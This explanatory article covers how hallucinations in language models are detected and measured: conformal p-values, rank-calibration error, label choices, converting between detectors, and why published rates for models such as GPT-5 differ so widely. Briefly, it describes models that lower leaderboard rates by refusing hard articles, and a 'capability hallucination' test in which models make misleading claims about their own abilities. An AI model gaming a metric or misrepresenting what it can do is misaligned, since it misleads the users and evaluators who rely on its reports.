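A newer method combines scores without turning them into probabilities of hallucination. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2026), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, start from a calibration set of n prompts to which the model reliably gives sound answers. For a new prompt, each score gets a *conformal p-value*:

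$$q = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration prompts that score at least as high}}{1 + n}$$

If 9 of 999 sound prompts score at least as high as the new one, q is 10/1,000, or 0.01. This is a percentile rank counted from the top, with only sound prompts in the reference set. Every p-value therefore measures how unusual a score would be for a sound prompt, whatever the units of the original score.

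A team can't simply raise an alarm whenever any p-value falls below 0.10. With seven independent scores, 52% of sound prompts would trigger at least one alarm. The multiple-testing procedure sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest and compares the j-th with a limit that allows for the number of tests. For a maximum false-alarm rate α, and leaving out a small safety margin, the limit is

$$\frac{\alpha}{1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{K}} \cdot \frac{j}{K}$$

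With three scores and α = 0.10, the limits are 0.018, 0.036 and 0.055. If the p-values are 0.030, 0.034 and 0.40, the smallest is above its limit of 0.018, but the second smallest is below its limit of 0.036, so the procedure flags the prompt. It would not have flagged the prompt if only one of the scores had been moderately unusual.

Li and colleagues' combined score had an average AUROC of 89.4% across their models, datasets and two kinds of labels, compared with 87.5% for the best single score and 87.2% for both plain averaging and majority voting. The gain is modest, but the best single score changed from one setting to another, and a user wouldn't know in advance which to pick. Bad scores can also worsen the combination. On conversational questions answered by Qwen3-4B, two individual scores beat it.

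The result is a flag with a limited false-alarm rate. A p-value of 0.01 doesn't mean a 99% chance of hallucination, because the calculation uses no hallucinated examples and no base rate. The flag applies to the prompt rather than to a single answer. Li and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each prompt and in most tests counted a prompt as sound if at least 18 were acceptable, so a flagged prompt may well have produced a correct answer. They calibrated on 1,000 sound prompts by default, and doubling that number changed the AUROC by at most 0.2 points.

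### Comparing measures without converting them

Someone who wants to know only which of two measures is better can avoid conversion altogether. The *rank-calibration error* of Huang and colleagues, which earlier showed how temperature affects different scores, compares positions instead of values. With U for the uncertainty of an answer, U′ for that of another random answer, and reg(u) for the average correctness of answers with uncertainty u, it is

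$$\mathrm{RCE} = \mathbb{E}_U\Big[\,\big|\,P(\mathrm{reg}(U') \ge \mathrm{reg}(U)) - P(U' \le U)\,\big|\,\Big]$$

An answer with less uncertainty than 90% of the others should belong to a group that is more often correct than 90% of the others. The error is the average departure from this rule. In practice, Huang and colleagues sort the answers into bins of equal size and compare each bin with the rest. Here is an invented example with five bins:

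| Bin | Average correctness | Other bins with lower uncertainty | Other bins at least as correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (least uncertain) | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 2 | 70% | 25% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 3 | 80% | 50% | 25% | 0.25 |
| 4 | 40% | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 5 (most uncertain) | 20% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The average gap is 0.10, and it would be the same if the uncertainties were in nats, in percent or squared. The method also works when correctness is a matter of degree, so it doesn't need a cut-off for "correct".

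Huang and colleagues prove that if correctness is yes or no and the rank-calibration error is zero, exactly one strictly decreasing function turns the uncertainty into a calibrated confidence. A large error is therefore a warning that no strictly decreasing curve, Platt's included, can fully calibrate the measure, because it ranks some answers in the wrong order.

If a score ranks answers in the wrong order, only a conversion that can change the order will fix it. Huang and colleagues used histogram binning, the same idea as the binned method that Vashurin and colleagues distrust. On GPT-3.5's trivia answers at a temperature of 1.5, it lowered the error of semantic entropy from 0.104 to 0.028. The two groups' advice conflicts less than it seems to, because reordering helps when the raw score's relationship to correctness really does reverse over part of its range, and hurts when a bin looks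 better than its neighbour only by chance. More labels make it easier to tell these cases apart.

Because the error is based on ranks, it doesn't reflect how much correctness changes across bins. If average correctness falls steadily from 51% in the first bin to 49% in the last, the error is zero, although the measure is almost useless. If correctness is 50% in every bin, the error is 0.5. A team should check both whether correctness falls in order and how far it falls from the first bin to the last.

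### Two calibrated scores can disagree on every answer

Suppose 30 of 100 answers are hallucinated. One detector gives all 100 answers a risk of 0.3. Another gives 0.9 to 30 answers, 27 of which are hallucinated, and 0.043 to the other 70, 3 of which are. Both are perfectly calibrated, since 30/100 is 0.3, 27/30 is 0.9 and 3/70 is about 0.043, but no answer gets the same score from both.

Further conversion can't fix this, because both scales are already correct. A calibrated risk is an average over all the answers that a detector can't distinguish from each other. The first detector can't distinguish between any of the answers, so each one gets the average for the whole set.

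The Brier score does show the difference. As Detommaso and colleagues explain, it is the sum of the squared calibration error and the uncertainty that remains once the score is known. The calibration error is zero for both detectors, which leaves

$$0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.3 \times (0.9 \times 0.1) + 0.7 \times (0.043 \times 0.957) \approx 0.056$$

The difference also affects costs. If a review costs €1 and a missed error costs €5, as in the earlier example, reviewing an answer saves money on average when its risk is above 20%. Under this rule, the first detector sends all 100 answers to review, which costs €100. The second sends 30 answers to review for €30 and misses 3 hallucinations, which cost €15, for a total of €45. Both teams followed the same rule with calibrated scores. With a threshold of 0.5, the first detector would flag nothing.

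### The converted score inherits its labels

A fitted curve gives the probability of whatever the labels recorded, so two curves can both be calibrated and still give different risks for the same raw score. Many studies label an answer by ROUGE-L, which measures how many words it shares, in the same order, with a reference answer. Answers below a chosen cut-off count as hallucinated. Suppose four answers with the same raw score have overlaps of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. A cut-off of 0.2 labels one of them hallucinated, for a fitted risk of 25%, while a cut-off of 0.8 labels three, for a risk of 75%.

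Changing the cut-off can change which method seems worth converting. In tests by Huang and colleagues, it moved the negative log-likelihood from worst to best. They found no principled way to choose a cut-off, and the choice matters even more on a set of open-ended questions, where the overlaps are spread more evenly between 0 and 1.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares two sets of labels for the same answers and scores, one from ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.3 and the other from a judge model, GPT-4o mini. These AUROCs are for Mistral 7B's answers to real Google searches. eRank estimates how many dimensions the model's hidden states occupy.

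| Score | ROUGE-L labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |

Semantic entropy rises from fourth place to first. The paper's headline figure is a drop of up to 45.9% for perplexity, calculated by dividing the difference by the lower score. As a share of the original 0.852, the drop is 31%. ROUGE-L's labels don't always give methods higher scores than the judge's labels do. On a Llama model's trivia answers, semantic entropy scored 0.832 with the judge's labels and 0.769 with ROUGE-L's.

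Length explains part of the discrepancy. Mistral's answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the ROUGE-L cut-off, whether they were right or wrong, so a score that grows with length looked like a good detector. Repeating an answer's sentences, which adds no information, raised the measured AUROC on the same questions from 0.85 to 0.96. Li and colleagues found a related effect with a score that measures word overlap between sampled answers, which did well against ROUGE-L labels but much worse against a judge's labels.

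The judge's labels are better than ROUGE-L's but far from perfect. Three people checked 200 answers, chosen to include many on which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed. They agreed with 40% of ROUGE-L's hallucination labels and 74% of the judge's. Each method flagged 96% of the answers that the people labelled hallucinated. The selection makes both methods, especially ROUGE-L, look worse than they would on ordinary answers. Still, a score calibrated on a judge's labels estimates the chance that this judge would label an answer hallucinated, which may differ from the chance that a person would.

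Two judges can also follow opposite rules about refusals to answer. *The Illusion of Progress* counts them as hallucinations. *CHORD* (2026), a detector that compares several models, puts them in the same class as correct answers, so that admitting uncertainty doesn't count as a confident error. Suppose that of 100 answers with the same score, 70 are correct, 10 are false and 20 are refusals. The calibrated risk is 30% under the first rule and 10% under the second. Neither rule is a mistake, but calibrated scores from tools that use different rules won't match.

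The same goes for the answers in the calibration set. *LM-Polygraph* (2023), the paper that introduced the library, normalised its scores with a binned method and warned that their quality "depends heavily on the size and diversity of the calibration dataset". If the base rate alone has changed, from π to π′, a team can correct the risk without starting again by adjusting the odds:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

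In the earlier example, a risk of 0.8 falls to 0.17 when the base rate falls from 50% to 5%. This correction for the base rate fails if the type of hallucination has also changed, for instance from varying guesses to repeated misconceptions, because the detector no longer separates hallucinations from sound answers as well as it did.

### Converting between two tools

The most reliable way to move from one detector to another, or to run both with a common threshold, is to score the same labelled answers with both.

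1. Write down what counts as a hallucination, including what to do with refusals and with true statements that aren't in the source.
2. Draw a random sample of answers from the software that will use the scores. A sample of flagged answers won't do, because it leaves out the ones the old tool missed.
3. Have people label the answers without seeing either score. If a judge model has to do most of the work, have people check a random part of it.
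4. Run both tools on every answer, with the prompts, sample counts and helper models fixed as they will be in use.
5. Set aside part of the answers for testing. Keep answers to the same question together, so that the test doesn't reward the curves for having seen it before.
6. On the rest, sort each tool's scores into a few bins and check that hallucinations become more common as the score rises. If they don't, stop and find out why.
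7. Fit one curve for each tool, with Platt scaling if labels are scarce and isotonic regression if they are plentiful.
8. On the test answers, check the calibration of both tools, overall and for the most important kinds of question. Compare their Brier scores, and count how many answers they flag in common.

The number of labels needed depends mostly on the range of scores near the threshold. If 5 of 50 answers in that range are hallucinated, the true frequency could easily be anywhere from 4% to 21%. A team that wants to act when the frequency reaches 20% can't tell from this sample whether it has, and labelling more answers with very high or very low scores won't help.

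The team can then use the two curves to convert a threshold from one detector to the other. With the Platt curves from the earlier example, a risk of 20% corresponds to a score of 0.40 on the first detector and 1.23 nats on the second. If both curves are accurate on the test answers, the team can switch between these thresholds and keep the same standard of risk.

The curves can't predict one detector's score from the other's. An answer that scores 0.40 on the first detector might score 0.2 nats on the second, or 6. If the detectors often differ like this and the team can run both, it can fit a combined score to the same labels, as Valentin and colleagues did. Whenever the model, the prompt or the users' questions change, the team needs newly labelled answers to check whether the old curves still hold.

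## Why do published hallucination rates for the same model differ so much?

Published hallucination rates for OpenAI's GPT-5 are as different as 1.4% and 81%. The 1.4% comes from Vectara's *hallucination-leaderboard* of August 2025, based on summaries of short documents. On a new version that Vectara launched in late 2025, GPT-5's rate was above 10%. A 2025 OpenAI chart gives the reasoning version of GPT-5 two rates on ordinary ChatGPT traffic, 4.5% and 4.8%. The 81% comes from a test of factual knowledge by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025).

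| Test | What the rate counts | GPT-5's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Vectara, old leaderboard | summaries with a hallucination | 1.4% |
| Vectara, new leaderboard | summaries with a hallucination | above 10% |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT traffic | incorrect claims | 4.5% |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT traffic | responses with a major incorrect claim | 4.8% |
| AA-Omniscience | wrong answers, out of all responses that weren't correct | 81% |

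Published rates for the same model can differ and all be accurate because the publishers chose different denominators, counted different units, used different detectors and thresholds, and gave the model different material.

### The denominator

AA-Omniscience consists of difficult questions with short, exact answers, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The model has no documents or search tools and is instructed to answer only if it is confident. A grading model then sorts each response into one of four classes. For a question about the energy content of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain, the response counts as not attempted.

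With i for incorrect answers, p for partially correct ones and a for questions not attempted, the hallucination rate is

$$\text{rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a}$$

The formula leaves out correct answers, so the 81% means when GPT-5 failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 81% of the time. It doesn't mean 81% of GPT-5's answers were wrong.

Dividing wrong answers by all responses that aren't correct can give a very accurate model a high hallucination rate. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test, Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting has the highest accuracy (79%) and the highest net score (67). The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so about 12% of its responses must be wrong. Since 21% aren't correct, the implied hallucination rate is about 57%. The published numbers are rounded, so the exact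 rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a published rate of 8%, one of the lowest on the page. A weak model can get a low rate by declining to answer most questions. For example, a hypothetical model might answer 10 out of 100 questions correctly and 5 incorrectly, and decline to answer the other 85.

| | Claude Fable 5.2 (derived) | Invented model |
|---|---|---|
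| Correct | 79 | 10 |
| Wrong | 12 | 5 |
| Partially correct or not attempted | 9 | 85 |
| Wrong, out of responses that weren't correct | 57% | 5.6% |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 12% | 5% |
| Wrong, out of attempted answers | about 13% | 33% |

The hypothetical model looks ten times better than Fable by the first rate and more than twice as bad by the last. Someone deciding whether to trust an answer they have received needs the last rate.

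The argument for Artificial Analysis' formula is that it separates how often a model guesses from how much it knows. Jackson and colleagues want the rate to show how likely a model is to answer incorrectly when it doesn't know the right answer, instead of giving a partial answer or admitting that it doesn't know. Suppose two models always guess when they don't know an answer, and always guess wrong. One knows 80% of the answers and the other knows 20%. As a share of all questions, their hallucination rates are 20% and 80%, although they behave the same way when they don't know. The formula gives both models 100%.

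Adding easy questions also doesn't lower the rate under this formula. If a publisher adds 100 questions that a model answers correctly, the model's wrong answers become a smaller share of all questions, but its rate stays the same. This is useful when a test changes. For example, Artificial Analysis removed questions from version 1.1 that had become too easy to help distinguish between models, which lowered most models' net scores.

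When the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all questions a model didn't answer correctly, it can rise as the model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines to answer 40. Its rate is 10 out of 50, or 20%. Its successor correctly answers 30 of the questions the old model declined, and responds to the rest in the same way. It now has 80 right, the same 10 wrong and 10 not attempted, so its rate is 10 out of 20, or 50%.

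The formula also scores each model on different questions. Fable's rate depends on about a fifth of the questions, probably the hardest, while a weak model's rate depends on nearly all of them. A model may also give a wrong answer confidently because it learned something false, not because it guessed.

A reader who knows a model's accuracy can convert the rate to a share of all questions:

$$\text{wrong answers out of all questions} = \text{rate} \times (1 - \text{accuracy})$$

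For GPT-5, this is 0.81 × 0.61, or 49%. The next table applies the conversion to three models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025. The last two columns are derived, and the final column excludes partially correct answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Published rate | Wrong, out of all questions | Wrong, out of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
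| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku has by far the lowest published rate because it answered far fewer of the questions it didn't know. When it did answer, it was wrong slightly more often than GPT-5. Declining to answer is useful in software that can then look up the answer, but it doesn't make the answers Haiku does give more reliable.

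Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), uses two denominators. Its headline finding, that all but three models are more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly, compares wrong and correct answers as shares of all questions. Haiku gets more questions wrong (about 22%) than right (16%), yet the same announcement gives it the lowest hallucination rate of any model, at 28% in one paragraph and 26% in another.

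Vectara's denominator is closer to the number of attempted answers. If a model refuses to summarise an article, Vectara leaves that article out of the hallucination rate and reports the share of articles the model did summarise as a separate *answer rate*. Under this rule, the invented model with 85 refusals would have a hallucination rate of 33%, not 5.6%.

A model can lower its hallucination rate on Vectara's leaderboard by refusing to summarise difficult articles. Suppose one model summarises 1,000 articles and hallucinates in 50 of the summaries, 40 of them on the 100 hardest articles, for a rate of 5%. A second model refuses to summarise those 100 articles and hallucinates in 10 of its 900 summaries. Its rate is 1.1%, although both models had the same rate on the 900 articles they both summarised.

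Vectara recognises this problem and included only models with an answer rate of at least 95% in its top 25. That limits the effect but doesn't remove it. A model with a hallucination rate of 3.3% and an answer rate of 95% would have a hallucination rate of about 8% if it had summarised the remaining articles and hallucinated in every one.

Vectara's old leaderboard dealt with refusals differently. It gave each model 1,000 short documents but calculated the rates from only the 831 that every model had summarised. This made the comparison fairer, because all the models were judged on the same documents, but a single model's refusal removed a document from every other model's rate. Content filters caused the refusals, sometimes by reacting to single words in harmless articles.

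### Claims or whole responses

OpenAI's chart of ChatGPT traffic gives each model's percentage of claims that are incorrect and its percentage of responses with at least one major incorrect claim. Models could browse the web in this test.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
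| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

For o3, the response-level rate is almost twice the claim-level rate, but for gpt-5-thinking the two are nearly equal. There is no fixed conversion factor because the relationship depends on how the errors are spread across responses. Suppose that 100 responses contain eight claims each, and 40 of the 800 claims are wrong (5%). The share of responses with an error is 40% if each error is in a different response, but only 5% if all the errors are in the same five responses.

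OpenAI's response rate also counts only major errors. The effect of this can be estimated from the last column of the table. If the claim rate is a percentage of all claims taken together, o3 made about 112 incorrect claims per 100 responses, but only 22 of those responses contained a major one. By the same estimate, gpt-5-thinking made 34 incorrect claims per 100 responses, and about 5 of those responses contained a major one. So many of the incorrect claims must have been minor, or several must have occurred in the same response.

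Whether hallucinations are measured by claims or by responses affects how large an improvement looks. Between o3 and gpt-5-thinking, the rate fell by 65% by claims and by 78% by responses. The choice can also change the order of two similar models, since o3 is slightly better than GPT-4o by claims and slightly worse by responses.

OpenAI published both measures again in December 2025 in *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, a safety report on GPT-5.2. According to the news site AIgazine, the report gives rates of 1.1% of claims and 7.3% of responses for GPT-5 Thinking, and 0.8% and 5.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. GPT-5's rate for claims was a quarter of the one in the earlier chart, but its rate for responses was 50% higher.

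A change in the difficulty of the questions would normally move both rates in the same direction. A more likely explanation is that the grading model split each response into more claims than before. Many of the extra claims would be simple and correct, which would lower the percentage of incorrect claims without changing whether a response contains a major error. If so, the splitting method affects published rates as well as the scores of single responses.

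### The detector and its threshold

Vectara counts a summary as hallucinated if its own detector, HHEM, scores it below 0.5. A score of 0.5 can mean different things with different detectors, so a new version of HHEM can change a model's rate even if the summaries stay the same.

This appears to have happened on the old leaderboard. Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* used HHEM-1.0 in November 2023 and HHEM-2.1 in August 2025. Each of the four models below has the same average summary length and answer rate in both versions, so Vectara apparently rescored the same summaries.

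| Model | Rate with HHEM-1.0 | Rate with HHEM-2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.5% | 1.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 5.1% | 5.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.6% | 11.3% |

Replacing HHEM-1.0 with HHEM-2.1 nearly halved the measured hallucination rates of the two GPT models and doubled that of the smallest Llama model, Llama 2 7B. Llama 2 7B's rate went from about twice GPT-4's to six times GPT-4's. No single correction could convert the old rates into the new ones, because some rose and others fell.

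Detectors also make mistakes, and these become part of the rate. If a detector flags a share s of hallucinated summaries and a share f of sound ones, and the true rate is π, the published rate will be

$$\text{published rate} = s\,\pi + f\,(1 - \pi)$$

The detector from the earlier example flags 80% of hallucinated answers and 10% of sound ones. A model with a true hallucination rate of 2% therefore gets a published rate of 11.4%, and one with a true rate of 10% gets 17%. The second model hallucinates five times as often as the first, but its published rate is only about one and a half times as high. False alarms affect the best models most, because nearly all of their answers are sound.

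HHEM-2.1 flagged only 1.4% of GPT-5's summaries, so it can't have raised many false alarms, but it may have missed some hallucinations. Tamber and colleagues built the FaithJudge leaderboard because of limitations in existing detectors, including Vectara's own. OpenAI's o3-mini had a hallucination rate of 0.8% on the old HHEM leaderboard at its high reasoning setting, and 12.5% on the FaithJudge leaderboard. Part of this difference arises because FaithJudge also covers question answering and writing text from structured data.

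### The test material

GPT-5's hallucination rate rose from 1.4% to above 10% when Vectara launched a new leaderboard with different articles and a different prompt. This is often the most confusing case because the company, the task and the name of the detector stayed the same.

The old documents were short, and most of them were news stories from CNN and the Daily Mail. The new set has more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects including law, medicine and finance. Vectara classifies slightly more than half of the articles as high complexity, including a page from a technical manual that explains how a processor's pins control the way it starts up.

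The old prompt asked for a concise summary that covered the core information and used only the passage. The new one also tells the model not to infer anything, to keep the passage's tone and stay below 20% of its length. It includes a sentence for the model to use to refuse if the text is unreadable or insufficient.

Vectara found that hallucination rates were consistently higher on complex articles and generally higher on long ones. The effect of length may arise partly because longer articles allow longer summaries, and a single unsupported claim makes the whole summary count as hallucinated. A model can therefore have a higher rate on long articles even if its claims are just as reliable.

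The detector changed too. The old leaderboard used HHEM-2.1, and the software company DEV.co lists HHEM-2.3 as the detector for the new one. The published rates don't show how much of GPT-5's increase came from the articles, the prompt or the detector.

Nor did the change affect every model equally:

| Model | Old leaderboard | New leaderboard at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
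| GPT-5 | 1.4% (high reasoning), 4.9% (minimal) | above 10% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | above 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | above 10% |

On the old leaderboard, GPT-5 with high reasoning had half the rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. On the new one, Flash-Lite ranked first, and GPT-5's rate was at least three times as high. A team summarizing short news stories could reasonably have chosen a different model from a team summarizing long technical documents.

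The reasoning setting also affects the rate. In the table, GPT-5's rate on the old documents, with the same detector, was 1.4% with high reasoning and 4.9% with minimal reasoning. Vectara's announcement of the new leaderboard doesn't give GPT-5's setting. The new rate is at least twice the old one if the setting was minimal, and at least seven times the old one if it was high.

Some published differences are small enough to be due to chance. In August 2025, TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* compared rates from the old leaderboard, 1.4% for GPT-5 and 1.49% for GPT-4o. The difference is less than one summary in a thousand. The leaderboard used 831 documents, so GPT-5's rate corresponds to about 12 summaries with hallucinations, and chance alone could easily produce a rate between 0.8% and 2.5%.

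### Three kinds of test at OpenAI

OpenAI has also changed the material it uses to test its own models. Two more recent safety reports, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) from July and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) from September, no longer use a sample of ordinary traffic to measure factual errors. Instead, they use conversations in which ChatGPT users had flagged an error by an earlier model. The new model answers again, and OpenAI reports two measures:

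- how often the new response contains any factual error
- how often it repeats the particular error that the user flagged

OpenAI warns that the first measure will be much higher on these conversations than in normal use. It therefore can't be compared with the 4.8% in the 2025 chart, even though both are rates for whole responses. The 2025 rate also counted only major errors, while the first measure counts any error.

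OpenAI's selection of conversations may also favour new models. Suppose a model makes random errors in 10% of its responses, and users flag some of them. If the same model answered those questions again, it would get many of them right. An equally reliable new model would too, so it would seem to have corrected many of the old model's mistakes. This doesn't affect a comparison between two new models on the same conversations, as long as neither produced the flagged errors. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at settings with little reasoning.

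Astra's best-known hallucination rate comes from a different test. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a rate of 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI lists this benchmark under alignment, next to tests of whether the model respects restrictions. The text above the table describes a test of "capability hallucination", in which a model makes misleading claims about what it can do. It also reports that Astra is three times less likely than Sol to make such claims, which matches the ratio of 12.2 to 4.2.

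The 4.2% is therefore probably the rate at which Astra makes false claims about itself, for example by offering to do something it has no tool for. If so, it doesn't measure how often Astra gets a date wrong or adds an unsupported detail to a summary. It is close to the 4.5% of incorrect claims that OpenAI reported for GPT-5, but the two numbers measure different things.

Even this rate changed on the day of the launch. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026), published in Fortune, reports that archived copies of the page show Astra's rate falling from 4.2% early in the afternoon of September 3 to 2% by the early evening, while Sol's fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. This changed Astra's rate from about a third of Sol's to about a fifth. OpenAI had restored both original figures by the following evening.

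OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. That variation is large relative to a rate of 4.2%. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy criticised the system card for giving "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items.

Knowing the number of items in each run would help explain the change. If each run had 100 items, 4.2% and 2% would differ by only about two errors, which could easily be chance. With 500 items, the difference would be near the limit of what chance usually produces. With 5,000, it would almost certainly mean that OpenAI had changed something about the model or the test. The similar drop in Sol's rate also suggests a change that affected both models, such as different grading or settings, but the published figures aren't enough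 to be sure.
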